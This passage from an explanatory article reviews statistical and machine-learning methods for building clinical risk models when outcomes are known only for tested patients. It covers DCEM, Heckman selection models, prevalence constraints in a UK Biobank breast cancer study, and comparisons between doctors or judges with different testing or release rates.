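2. **Testing model.** Fit a second model that predicts testing from the recorded features and group. Its predictions, the testing probabilities eᵢ, then stay fixed.
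3. **Expectation step (E-step).** Give each patient a label Qᵢ. For a tested patient, this is the test result. For an untested patient, it is the risk model's current prediction, such as 0.3. Labels of this kind are called soft labels because they can lie between 0 and 1.
4. **Maximization step (M-step).** Refit the risk model to everyone, using these labels and a penalty. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model stops improving.

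In the M-step, the risk model chooses its predictions rᵢ to minimise

Σ [L(Qᵢ, rᵢ) + Qᵢ × L(Ỹᵢ, rᵢeᵢ)],

where L(q, p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This function, called cross-entropy, is smallest when the prediction p equals the label q. The first term therefore keeps each prediction close to its current label. The second compares the recorded label with rᵢeᵢ, the predicted probability that the patient has a test and it comes back positive.

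For an untested patient the recorded label is zero, and the second term becomes −Qᵢ log(1 − rᵢeᵢ). This penalty rises with the predicted risk, and it rises more steeply if the testing probability is high. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best prediction for a single untested patient. If the patient's soft label is 30%, the result is:

| Testing probability | Prediction after one M-step |
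|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 30.0% |
| 10% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 26.6% |
| 90% | 23.8% |

Chang and Wiens argue that lowering predictions more where testing is common counteracts disparate censorship, because labeling untested patients as negative makes often-tested patients look sicker than seldom-tested ones. If the testing probability is zero, the penalty is zero and the soft label does not change, because no similar patient has a test result to learn from.

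The penalty is hard to justify from the causal assumptions alone. Under those assumptions, tested and untested patients with the same features are equally likely to be sick, so the lack of a test is no reason to lower a patient's predicted risk. Chang and Wiens show that the penalty disappears if they replace the testing probability with the actual decision, which is zero for an untested patient. The evidence for it is therefore mainly experimental. In one set of simulations, the median AUC was 0.791 with the penalty, 0.767 without it, and 0.676 when they omitted it and filled in the missing labels only once.

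DCEM's predicted risks also shouldn't be read as probabilities. For a tested patient with the disease, both terms of the loss push the prediction upwards, so positive results effectively count twice. Suppose 10% of patients with a given set of features are sick. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, repeating the steps leads to a predicted risk of about 16% to 18%, depending on how many of these patients clinicians test. This has little effect on the ranking of patients, which is what Chang and Wiens evaluate, but a hospital that uses a risk threshold would need to recalibrate the model.

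### How well does DCEM work?

In the simulation described earlier, where clinicians tested a quarter of patients, Chang and Wiens also measured unfairness with the ROC gap, the area between the two groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of sick patients a model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, at every threshold.

Tested-only training ranked patients slightly better than DCEM in the typical case, with a median AUC of 0.815 compared with 0.787. Labelling untested patients as negative gave a median AUC of 0.657. DCEM had the smallest median ROC gap between groups of the methods compared, at 0.030. The next smallest was 0.034, for a method that filters out labels that seem wrong, but that method's AUC was only 0.677. DCEM's largest ROC gap across the simulated relationships was 0.060, compared with 0.083 for tested-only training.

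DCEM's advantage depends on how many patients are tested and who they are. It did best when clinicians undertested the group with more disease and tested at least an eighth of all patients. When they tested fewer than about one in twelve, it did worse than other methods on both measures. When they tested three quarters or more, training only on tested patients was about as good and much simpler. DCEM also lost its advantage in fairness when the group with more disease was tested more often, because even labels that count untested patients as negative then tend to rank patients in the right order.

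In the earlier sepsis task, DCEM's median AUC came close to that of a model trained on all the recorded diagnoses (0.620 against 0.633). But its median ROC gap between Black and White patients was 0.105, and three of the eight methods compared had smaller gaps, from 0.070 to 0.088. One of these, a model trained on a single racial group, had an AUC of 0.342, so its small gap had no practical value. Some hospitals might reasonably prefer another of the three, DragonNet, which had a gap of 0.088 and an AUC of 0.593. Even the model trained on all the diagnoses had a larger gap than DCEM.

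The simulated testing decisions in this task depended on breathing rate, blood pressure and race, with some randomness. The risk model's inputs included both vital signs, and the testing model could also use race. DCEM's assumption about unrecorded information was therefore true by construction in both experiments, so neither shows how the method would perform if clinicians also responded to signs they didn't record.

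### Leaving out features that mainly predict testing

Developers can sometimes reduce the distortion more easily by removing inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra inputs can make predictions worse when the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the true one, as it is when labels count untested patients as healthy.

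Their rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in the model's other features, it is related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Leaving it out also helps if it affects the recorded outcome but has no relation to the true one. They prove this for linear models, with accuracy measured by average squared error.

In the earlier two-district example, home district is such a feature. When untested patients are labeled negative, dropping it changes the predicted risks from 6.7% and 4.3% to 5.5% for everyone. This removes the false difference and reduces the average squared error from 21.7 to 20.3 (in squared percentage points). The improvement is small because the true risk is 10%, so most of the error comes from cases clinicians missed in both districts.

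A feature can also suggest that a person has had fewer actual events but is more likely to have another one recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of offenders, but is more likely to be arrested again. Similarly, if two patients have the same number of recorded infections, the one whose clinic tests far more often has probably had fewer infections in total but is more likely to have the next one recorded.

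Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on data from the health programme discussed earlier, which used predicted cost as a proxy for health need. They trained one model on 150 features and a second on 128 of them, leaving out demographic information and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. This test involved a cost proxy rather than missing test results, so it is indirect evidence about undertesting.

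Leaving out a feature is most useful when developers have to use untested-as-negative labels and have good reason to think the feature affects testing but not disease, as a clinic's opening hours might. Leaving it out does harm if the feature is also a real sign of disease. In tested-only training, it can also make predictions worse because the feature becomes unrecorded information, as group does when it is dropped. The recorded labels can't show how a feature relates to undiagnosed disease. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of people, or simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions.

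### Restricting the model to patients it can serve

If some kinds of patients are rarely tested, a developer can also choose not to make predictions for them. In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) propose training one neural network to predict who has a recorded outcome and another to predict the outcome itself. The first network checks whether a new patient resembles those with recorded outcomes. If so, the second predicts the patient's risk. Otherwise, the system leaves the decision to a clinician. A second version, which uses a single network for both tasks, worked better with small datasets.

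They tested this on simulated patients and on two real health datasets, one on diabetes and one on COVID-19, after hiding the outcomes of 5% to 40% of people. On the real datasets, the two-network version stayed within 0.005 of the AUC of an ideal comparison model. Three existing correction methods, which made predictions for everyone, did worse for people with hidden outcomes than for the rest, by 5% to 8% on average in the COVID-19 data and 15% to 33% in the diabetes data.

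This comparison favours the new method because Chauhan and colleagues scored it only on the patients it accepted, but scored the correction methods on everyone. They scored the ideal model only on people whose outcomes weren't hidden. The results show that the system can identify patients for whom it has good training data. It makes no predictions for the patients it rejects, so the results can't show an improvement for them.

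Restriction suits a model meant to help with patients like those clinicians already test, especially if only a few kinds of patients lack results. It is much less useful for finding missed disease. In the emergency department that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery after only 2.9% of visits, so a system limited to patients likely to have been tested would exclude almost everyone.

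It can also exclude one group far more than another. In the two-group example, clinicians test half of A and a fifth of B. A system that estimated the probability of testing from a patient's group, and required at least 30%, would serve everyone in A and nobody in B. Chauhan and colleagues recognise that the excluded patients may belong to marginalised groups, but argue that referring them to clinicians avoids harming their care. That is reasonable when clinicians judge those patients well, but if the group is undertested, the system sends its patients back to the clinicians who have been missing their disease.

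## Can outside medical knowledge make up for unrecorded information?

Weighting and doubly robust estimation fail when clinicians act on signs that nobody recorded. An analyst can still try to model how the missing information affects both testing and disease, then narrow the range of answers using facts from outside the records, such as how common the disease is. The usual starting point is Heckman's selection model, which was developed to study wages.

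### Heckman's two equations

Suppose the outcome is a measurement, such as how narrow a patient's coronary arteries are. The model has one equation for testing and one for the outcome:

T = 1 if X·γ + u > 0

Y = X·β + v.

Here X·γ and X·β are weighted sums of the recorded features. The error term u stands for everything else that affects whether the patient gets the test, and v for everything else that affects the arteries. Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution.

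The correlation between u and v captures unrecorded information. For the patient in the earlier example who is grey and sweating, u and v are both likely to be high. A fully booked catheterisation laboratory lowers u but does not affect v. In *Is the Magic Still There?*, a review of how criminologists use the model, Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) explain that any unrecorded factor that affects both selection and outcome enters both error terms and makes them correlated. If the correlation is zero, an ordinary regression on tested patients gives the right answer.

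Otherwise, the average outcome among tested patients is

E[Y | X, T = 1] = X·β + c × λ(X·γ),

where c is the covariance of u and v (with the variance of u set to 1). The term λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the patient's chance of getting the test. It is 1.8 if that chance is 10%, 0.8 if it is 50% and 0.2 if it is 90%, so selection distorts the results most for the kinds of patients clinicians seldom test. Heckman's method first fits a model of testing to all patients and calculates λ for each tested one. It then adds λ to the outcome regression as an extra feature.

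### A variable that affects only testing

The second step has to separate the effect of X from the effect of λ, even though λ is calculated from X. If both equations use the same features, this is possible only because the relationship between λ and X is curved, and the curve is slight. As the chance of a test rises from 30% to 50% to 70%, λ falls from 1.16 to 0.80 to 0.50, which is close to a straight line. Bushway and colleagues cite sentencing studies in which the correlation between λ and the severity of the crime was 0.9 or higher. A correlation this strong makes the corrected estimates very imprecise, and an uncorrected regression can be more reliable, according to *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000).

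Analysts can avoid this with an exclusion restriction, which means including a variable that affects testing but not disease. The number of free slots in the catheterisation laboratory might qualify. If patients tested on busy days have narrower arteries than patients with the same records tested on quiet days, clinicians are probably saving scarce slots for patients who look ill.

Such variables are hard to find. Bushway and colleagues found potentially valid ones in only four of the 25 criminology articles they reviewed. *Testing exclusion restrictions and additive separability in sample selection models* (Huber and Mellace, 2014) proposes a test of this restriction together with another standard assumption. But passing a statistical test can't prove that a variable has no effect on disease, so the analyst also needs to understand how clinicians make the decision.

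Without an exclusion restriction, the correction depends on the assumed shape of the equations and error terms. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) and *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) weaken those assumptions, showing how to estimate the effects of features without an exclusion restriction and without assuming normally distributed errors. The 2025 method needs at least one continuous feature, such as age. It also lets the correction term take almost any shape, so the average size of that term cannot be separated from the average outcome. The method can therefore estimate how outcomes differ between patients, but not the overall level of disease.

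### Why yes-or-no outcomes are harder

Most risk models predict whether a patient has a disease, rather than the value of a measurement. Bushway and colleagues point out that Heckman's two-step method has no simple equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes, although many researchers have added a correction term to a logistic regression anyway. A yes-or-no result provides less evidence about unrecorded information than a measurement does, because it shows only how many patients with the same features are positive, not how widely they vary. According to McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, estimating the overall disease rate requires assumptions about the distribution of the errors even with a valid exclusion restriction.

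McGovern and colleagues studied HIV in a rural area of South Africa, where 45% of 16,947 women agreed to a test in 2010. Of those tested, 27% had HIV. Late in the survey, interviewers offered a food voucher to the first person they met in each household. Among women who received one, 58% took the test, compared with 42% of other women, and a larger share of their tests were positive. This suggests that women persuaded by the voucher were more likely to have HIV than those who would have taken the test anyway.

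Using recorded features to fill in the missing test results gave an HIV prevalence of 28%. A selection model that used the vouchers and the interviewer's identity gave 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 41%. But 42% of women with a voucher still refused the test, so the estimate for them depends on the assumed link between refusing and having HIV. Interviewers also didn't hand out the vouchers at random, although recipients and non-recipients had similar recorded characteristics once the researchers accounted for the month of the interview.

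### A model in which risk drives testing

Balachandar and colleagues adapt Heckman's approach to medicine by assuming that clinicians decide whom to test mainly by risk. Their model for yes-or-no outcomes is

r = X·β_Y + Z

P(Y = 1) = sigmoid(r)

P(T = 1) = sigmoid(αr + X·β_Δ).

The sigmoid function turns a score into a probability. The terms are:

- **r**, the risk score, is the logarithm of the patient's odds of disease. It combines the recorded features, weighted by β_Y, with the unrecorded information Z.
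- **Z** varies between patients with the same record. The parameter σ² controls how widely it varies.
- **α** is how steeply testing rises with risk. If α is 1, doubling a patient's odds of disease doubles the odds of a test. If α is 2, it quadruples them.
- **β_Δ** describes how features change the chance of a test among patients at equal risk. If clinicians undertest a group at every level of risk, the group has a negative coefficient here.

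The earlier two-group example happens to fit this model. In both groups, the unrecorded sign multiplies the odds of disease by about 8.1 and the odds of a test by 13.5, so α is 1.24. At equal risk, the odds of a test are one sixth as high for patients in B as for patients in A, and β_Δ captures this difference.

Balachandar and colleagues prove that Heckman's model is a special case of their general approach, in which the outcome is a measurement equal to r and Z is normally distributed. The errors in Heckman's model are correlated because Z raises risk and risk raises the chance of a test. When the outcome is yes or no, the data can't determine both α and σ², so the analyst has to fix the value of one.

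### Known prevalence and expertise

Two constraints add outside medical knowledge to the model. The prevalence constraint sets the average risk across all patients, tested or not, to a known figure, either exactly or approximately. The expertise constraint assumes that certain features affect testing only through risk, so their coefficients in β_Δ are zero. Balachandar and colleagues give height as an example, because a tall woman and a short woman with the same cancer risk should be equally likely to be tested.

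In the two-group example, clinicians find 110 cases among 700 tested patients and leave 1,300 patients untested. Without further assumptions, the disease rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 70.5%. If the analyst knows that 10% of the 2,000 patients have the disease, there must be exactly 90 missed cases. But the total doesn't show which group they belong to:

| Where the 90 missed cases are | Disease rate in A | Disease rate in B |
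|---|---|---|
| All in A | 16% | 4% |
| 30 in A and 60 in B (the truth) | 10% | 10% |
| All in B | 7% | 13% |

The model selects between these possibilities using its assumptions about how risk affects testing. If we knew that the prevalence was 10% in each group, we could calculate that there are 30 missed cases in A and 60 in B. We still wouldn't know which untested patients in B are sick, or how their risk varies with other features.

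Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one parameter can't, on average, make the others less certain. If θ is a parameter of interest and k is the one to fix, the law of total variance gives

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | k)] + Var(E[θ | k]).

The left side is the uncertainty about θ before the analyst learns k, and the first term on the right is the average uncertainty afterwards. The last term can't be negative, so learning k can't raise the uncertainty on average. The average uncertainty falls if the best estimate of θ depends on k.

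For example, suppose an analyst considers prevalences of 8% and 12% equally likely. The analyst would estimate 33 missed cases in B at 8% and 87 at 12%, with a standard deviation of 10 either way. Learning the true prevalence would reduce the overall standard deviation from 29 to 10. But assuming the wrong prevalence can also reduce it, making the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

In simulations with 200 datasets, each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate, although the expertise constraint didn't improve the accuracy of σ². The researchers generated the data from the same model they then fitted, and the constraints were true, so the simulations don't show that these conditions hold in a hospital.

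### The breast cancer study

Balachandar and colleagues applied the model to 54,746 women in the UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers. The women were 45 or younger at the start of a ten-year period, during which 51% had a mammogram. About 3% of the women who had a mammogram were diagnosed with breast cancer in that period.

The model used a genetic risk score, previous breast biopsies, age at first period, height, deprivation, race and age. The researchers set the prevalence at 2%, based on national cancer statistics, and α at 1. They allowed genetic risk, deprivation, race and age to affect whether people at equal risk were tested, but not previous biopsies, age at first period or height.

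They checked the model in three ways by comparing the fifth of women with the lowest inferred values and the fifth with the highest:

| Check | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Tested women: cancer diagnosis, by inferred risk | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Untested women seen later: cancer diagnosis by then, by inferred risk | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Family history of breast cancer, by inferred unrecorded information | 7.5% | 15.6% |

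The second check matters most because the model was trained without outcomes for untested women. But the check covers only those who returned for a later visit, and a diagnosis by then still depended on someone looking for cancer. The model's AUC was 0.63 in both tested and untested women, compared with 0.60 for a model that labelled untested women negative. Among untested women, the diagnosis rate in the fifth with the highest predicted risk was 2.5 times that in the lowest fifth for both models, so the improvement in ranking was modest.

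The family history check is encouraging because the model wasn't given family history. But the model estimates a woman's unrecorded information partly from whether she had a mammogram and a diagnosis. Family history makes both more likely, so it could be associated with the model's estimates even if other parts of the model were wrong.

### A false fall in risk with age

The prevalence constraint had a clearer effect on how estimated breast cancer risk changed with age. Without it, estimated risk rose and then fell, although earlier research shows that risk keeps rising over these ages.

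The false fall comes from screening policy. The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Women who were 40 to 45 at the start of the study turned 50 during it, so many had a routine mammogram. Younger women rarely have one without a specific reason, so those who did were at unusually high risk for their age. Among tested women, cancer was therefore less common in the oldest group than in the middle one.

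A model without the prevalence constraint extends the high risk of tested younger women to the many untested ones. When overall prevalence is fixed at 2%, the model can't do this without predicting too many cancers in total, so it assigns untested younger women a lower risk. Models trained only on tested women also wrongly predicted that risk falls with age, as did models that used inverse probability weighting based on recorded features.

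Labelling untested women negative also removed the false fall in risk with age, because it kept estimated risk low among younger women. The corrected age curve is therefore evidence that ruling out high risk in untested women helps, but not that the 2% figure is exactly right.

### Genetic risk and race

The model also estimates who is tested less often than their risk would suggest. This was true of women with high genetic risk, who were more likely to have cancer. Balachandar and colleagues suggest that the women's doctors may not have had their genetic information. If so, the doctors were not ignoring genetic scores, and using the scores could improve testing.

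The size of this effect depends on α, which the researchers chose. Suppose a higher genetic score adds 0.5 to the log-odds of cancer but only 0.1 to the log-odds of a test. If α is 1, risk alone should have added 0.5 to the log-odds of a test, so the shortfall is 0.4. If α is 2, the shortfall is 0.9, and if α is 0.2, there is none. When the researchers raised α from 1 to 2, the estimated underuse of genetic information grew, as in this example, while most other estimates changed little. Threshold tests for discrimination also require an assumption about how risk affects decisions.

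The estimates suggested that Black and Asian women had fewer mammograms than White women at the same risk, but both 95% confidence intervals included zero because the study had few women in these groups. The result is consistent with undertesting but doesn't establish it.

### Can published prevalence be trusted?

National cancer statistics count diagnosed cancers, while the prevalence constraint is meant to include undiagnosed ones. In the breast cancer study, tested women who were diagnosed make up about 1.5% of the whole sample. Setting the prevalence at 2% therefore implies that roughly 1% of untested women, or 200 to 300 women, also had cancer. Only about 13 untested women (0.05%) had a diagnosis.

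Some untested women surely had undiagnosed cancer, but the gap could also arise because the sample differs from the country as a whole. The ten-year period came before the women joined the UK Biobank, so anyone who died of breast cancer during those years couldn't have taken part.

National cancer rates can be too high for UK Biobank volunteers of some ages and too low for others. Li, Dite and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, found that women who joined before age 45 had 13% more breast cancer diagnoses than national rates predict, while older women had fewer than predicted. They suggest that the younger women may have had more screening. Their study covers the years after women joined, so it doesn't provide the right figure for the years before.

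To test their result, Balachandar and colleagues raised and lowered the assumed cancer rate among untested women by half, which changes the overall prevalence to about 2.2% or 1.8%. The estimated effects of the features stayed similar. Li and colleagues also note that the UK Biobank can give sound estimates of relative risk even when its absolute risks are wrong. The model may therefore rank women well even if the assumed 2% prevalence is wrong, but a clinic that used its predicted risks to decide whom to screen would need a more reliable prevalence estimate.

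A single prevalence also can't account for differences between groups. *Ethnicity and breast cancer incidence in over 329,500 women in England* (Gathani, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports yearly rates at ages 25 to 49 of 83.0 diagnoses per 100,000 White women, 79.4 per 100,000 Black Caribbean women and 51.9 per 100,000 Black African women. The breast cancer model put Black African and Black Caribbean women in one category.

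Using a separate rate for each group might not help, because these rates also depend on who gets diagnosed. Gathani and colleagues note that groups may differ in how often women attend screening or see a doctor about symptoms, although earlier research attributed most of the difference in rates to known risk factors. In the two-group example, setting each group's prevalence to its diagnosis rate would be the same mistake as labelling every untested patient negative.

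### When a survey supplies the prevalence

A survey that tests people regardless of symptoms doesn't rely on clinicians to decide whom to test, but people can still decline. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* reports that in some national HIV surveys, as many as 30% of people had no test result. Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, re-examined a 2007 survey in Zambia in which 12.3% of tested men had HIV, and a selection model raised the estimate to 20.1%. In Zimbabwe, the same method raised the estimate for men much less, from 14.8% to 15.1%, so the error from refusals can vary greatly between surveys of the same disease.

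Test errors matter too, especially for rare diseases. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows that when few people have a disease, false positives largely determine how far the measured prevalence is from the true one. Suppose 1% of people have been infected with a virus, and an antibody test detects 88.6% of infections and gives a correct negative result to 99.7% of uninfected people. A survey using this test would find that about 1.2% of people test positive. If the test were correct for only 98% of uninfected people, the survey would find 2.9%. A constraint based on that figure would set the disease rate at almost three times its true value.

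*Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses the first pair of accuracy figures to estimate infection rates in Munich, with a method that accounts for unrepresentative samples, missing results and test errors together. An analyst could use the resulting range as an approximate constraint on prevalence, which would carry the survey's uncertainty into the risk model.

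### When testing doesn't follow risk

The expertise constraint can also be wrong. In the breast cancer study, it assumes that a previous biopsy affects testing only by changing a woman's risk. But a woman who has had a biopsy may already have follow-up appointments or worry more about cancer, and so have more mammograms than another woman at the same risk. The model would then tend to treat her extra mammograms as evidence of higher risk. The study's robustness checks varied the assumed prevalence, the distribution of unrecorded information, and α, but kept the same expertise constraint.

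The model also assumes that unrecorded information which raises risk makes testing more likely. Estimates from the South African survey showed the opposite, with women who had HIV less likely to agree to a test. Doctors may similarly avoid invasive tests in frail, high-risk patients. A model with α fixed at 1 can't represent either case.

A single α also can't represent clinicians who judge risk better in one group than another. In the version of the two-group example where clinicians overlook the sign in B, testing rises with risk in A but not in B. β_Δ can lower B's testing rate at every level of risk, but it can't remove the link between risk and testing in B while keeping it in A. An analyst could give each group its own α, but would then need more data or outside knowledge to estimate each one. An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can report bounds instead.

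Other models account for different kinds of unequal care. In *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, Chiang and Shanmugam (2024) model patients' illness over time, with some groups able to differ in how sick they are when they start care, how fast they get worse, and how often they have follow-up visits at the same severity. They show that ignoring any of these differences can bias estimates of how ill patients are. Among heart failure patients, accounting for them changed which patients the model classified as high-risk.

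Direct observations of the true outcome can replace some of these assumptions. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million residents' reports of city problems with government inspection ratings. Residents of some neighbourhoods report problems less readily than others, and the ratings cover only some problems and places. A medical equivalent would combine ordinary records with definitive test results from a sample of patients. Unlike a single prevalence figure, those results could also show how risk varies among patients whom clinicians would not have tested.

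## What can be learned from differences between decision-makers?

The constraints on prevalence and expertise use knowledge from outside the records. The records themselves may also help, because some clinicians order tests more readily than others. If chance decides which doctor a patient sees, a doctor who tests more reveals outcomes for patients like those whom a colleague sends home without a test.

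Suppose A and B in the earlier example are doctors instead of groups. Each sees 1,000 patients with the same recorded features, and 10% of each doctor's patients have the disease. As before, A tests 500 patients and finds 70 cases, while B tests 200 and finds 40. If A would test everyone B would test, A's 300 extra tests found 30 extra cases, a yield of 10%. This yield can't be calculated from B's results alone, and someone who applied B's yield of 20% to 300 more tests would expect 60 more cases instead of 30.

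The comparison requires the two doctors to see similar patients. This is plausible if each arriving patient goes to the next free doctor, but not if senior doctors take the sickest. The earlier analysis of variation in heart testing between shifts relies on a similar assumption.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences to compare a model with human decision-makers without filling in any missing outcomes. It calls the method contraction, because it starts with the most lenient person's decisions and shrinks them. In the case of bail, it works as follows:

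1. Take all the cases of the judge who releases the largest share of defendants. Suppose this judge releases 900 of 1,000.
2. Rank the 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are known, by the model's predicted risk.
3. Choose a lower release rate, such as 80%, and let the model detain the 100 released defendants with the highest predicted risk.
4. Count how many of the remaining 800 failed to appear in court, and divide by 1,000. If 60 failed to appear, the failure rate is 6%.
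5. Compare this with a judge who released 80% of similar defendants. If 75 of that judge's 1,000 defendants failed to appear, the failure rate is 7.5%, and the model did better.

For medical tests, an analyst would start with the doctor who tests most and remove the tests of patients with the lowest predicted risk until the number left matches that of a colleague who tests less. The analyst would then compare how many cases the two sets of tests found.

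Contraction is better for studying unnecessary testing than missed disease, because only tested patients have results. Its estimates may also be imprecise, because they rely on the caseload of one or a few decision-makers.

The result also describes the judge and model combined. A model acting alone might release 50 of the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained, and those 50 could add anywhere from 0 to 5 percentage points to its failure rate. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that this kind of evaluation gives a single value from the range that the data allow. D'Amour reports that Ben-Michael and colleagues have since clarified and improved such heuristics and applied their methods to a criminal justice setting.

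### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied these ideas to data on 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Judges received cases almost at random, so the researchers could group judges by leniency and use contraction to compare the model with stricter judges.

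The study's best-known numbers come from a simulation in which the model makes all the release decisions. If it detained as many people as the judges did, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7%. If it instead kept failures at the same level, it could detain up to 41.9% fewer people.

Unlike contraction, this simulation has the model release some people whom judges detained. The researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, starting from released defendants with similar records. If judges had detained them for good reasons that nobody recorded, the estimates would be too optimistic. As Rambachan and colleagues note, Kleinberg's team therefore repeated the evaluation under different assumptions about how much more often detained defendants would fail to appear.

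### Training a model on several doctors' decisions

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses differences between decision-makers to train a model as well as to evaluate one. It treats the assigned doctor as an instrumental variable, which means that the assignment affects testing but is unrelated to disease among patients with the same record, like the free laboratory slots discussed earlier. The assigned doctor fits this description if assignment is random and the disease is already present when the patient arrives. The fit is worse if the outcome is a later event, such as death, that the doctor's treatment could also affect.

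With two doctors, their formula for the disease rate among patients with the same record is

disease rate = (share found sick by A − share found sick by B) / (share tested by A − share tested by B).

In the example, this is (7% − 4%)/(50% − 20%) = 10%, which is the true disease rate. With more doctors, the numerator and denominator become covariances. The calculation gives the yield of A's extra tests, which equals the disease rate for everyone only if the extra patients have the disease as often as patients overall. In the example they do, because A's testing rate is 30 percentage points higher than B's both for patients with the unrecorded sign and for patients without it.

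More generally, the difference between doctors' testing rates must be unrelated to risk among patients with the same record. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct if and only if this holds. They give three cases in which it does:

- The record contains everything needed to predict the disease.
- The unrecorded factors that affect testing are independent of those that affect disease.
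- Unrecorded information raises or lowers every doctor's testing rate by the same number of percentage points, as in the example.

These are strong conditions. A third doctor, C, might test 90% of patients with the sign, like A, but only 10% of the rest. C would then test 260 patients and find 58 cases. Compared with C, doctor A orders 240 extra tests and finds 12 extra cases, so the formula gives a disease rate of 5%. That is the correct rate for patients without the sign, who received all of A's extra tests, but it is wrong for patients as a whole. This pattern seems likely in practice, since most doctors would test a patient who looks very ill and differ mainly over the others.

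Research on bail has also extrapolated from observed decision-makers to a hypothetical one whose decisions would reveal every outcome. In the original example, cases found rise from 4% to 7% of patients as the testing rate rises from 20% to 50%. A straight line through those points reaches 12% when everyone is tested. This overestimates the true rate of 10%, because once A's testing rate passes 60%, all patients with the sign have been tested and further tests find cases less often.

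### What the doctors' decisions can only bound

If the condition for the exact formula might not hold, Chen and colleagues calculate a range instead. Based on A's decisions, the disease rate could be anywhere from 7% (the cases found) to 57% (those cases plus everyone untested). Based on B's, it could be anywhere from 4% to 84%. If patients were assigned at random, the same rate must lie in both ranges, so the analyst can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Here that gives 7% to 57%, the same range as A's decisions give alone.

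With more detailed records, the limits for different kinds of patients may come from different doctors. For example, one doctor might test most young patients with chest pain, while another tests most older patients who are short of breath. The combined ranges can be narrower than those from any one doctor, and they are the narrowest possible under these assumptions.

To train a classifier, the method gives each patient a provisional label, sick or healthy, and a weight for how much a mistake on that patient counts. When it uses the exact formula, it labels patients sick if their estimated risk is above 50%, and the weight grows with the distance from 50%. When it has only a range for a patient's risk and that range includes 50%, it labels the patient sick if the midpoint is above 50% and healthy if it is below. This rule minimises the largest number of classification errors that the range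 allows.

A patient with a risk range of 7% to 57% gets the label healthy because the midpoint is 32%. That makes sense if a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, as this version of the method assumes. But an emergency department that considers a heart test at a risk of 2% would want to test this patient, so it would need to give missed cases more weight before using the method.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned one to each application at random, and hid the outcomes of applications the officers rejected. The officers' decisions depended partly on a factor related to repayment but hidden from the models.

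Inverse probability weights made little difference when training on accepted applications, as we would expect when decisions depend on unrecorded information. The new methods' advantage grew as the hidden factor became more important. The version that used ranges did better than the exact formula, even when the formula's condition was true. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the exact formula requires dividing one estimate by another.

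This ratio becomes unstable when doctors test at similar rates. If A and B each saw 1,000 patients and A ordered only ten more tests, then five extra positive results due to chance would change the estimated disease rate by 50 percentage points.

### Doctors also differ in skill

When researchers compare liberal and strict doctors, they often assume that the liberal doctor tests everyone the strict one would test, plus some others. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. It can fail if one doctor is better than the other at recognising who is ill, because they may then choose different patients. Rambachan and colleagues consider monotonicity particularly unlikely when the variation comes from randomly assigned decision-makers.

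In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found evidence that radiologists differ in skill as well as in their willingness to diagnose. They studied radiologists who looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays in the US Veterans Health Administration. Those with higher diagnosis rates tended to miss more cases, which the researchers identified from later records. If radiologists differed only in their willingness to diagnose, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. In the researchers' model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. They suggest that less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients because they regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm.

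The same pattern would make the formula for two doctors give absurd answers. Suppose doctor D tests 25% of patients but doesn't notice the sign, and so finds only 25 cases in 250 tests. Doctor B orders 50 fewer tests but finds 40 cases. Because D found 15 fewer cases than B, the formula would give D's 50 extra tests a yield of −30%.

Differences in skill can also produce a wrong but plausible estimate. If B tests 200 patients but overlooks the sign, B finds only 20 cases. Doctor A then finds 50 more cases than B with 300 more tests, so the formula gives a disease rate of 16.7% instead of 10%.

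Contraction can also mislead in this case. All the patients have the same record, so a model that uses only the record cannot rank them. If it cancels 300 of A's 500 tests at random, the remaining 200 will find about 28 cases, while B finds 20 with the same number of tests. The model appears to do better than B because doctor A had already picked out many of the patients with the sign. A fair comparison would therefore also show how many cases are found when an analyst cancels A's tests at random.

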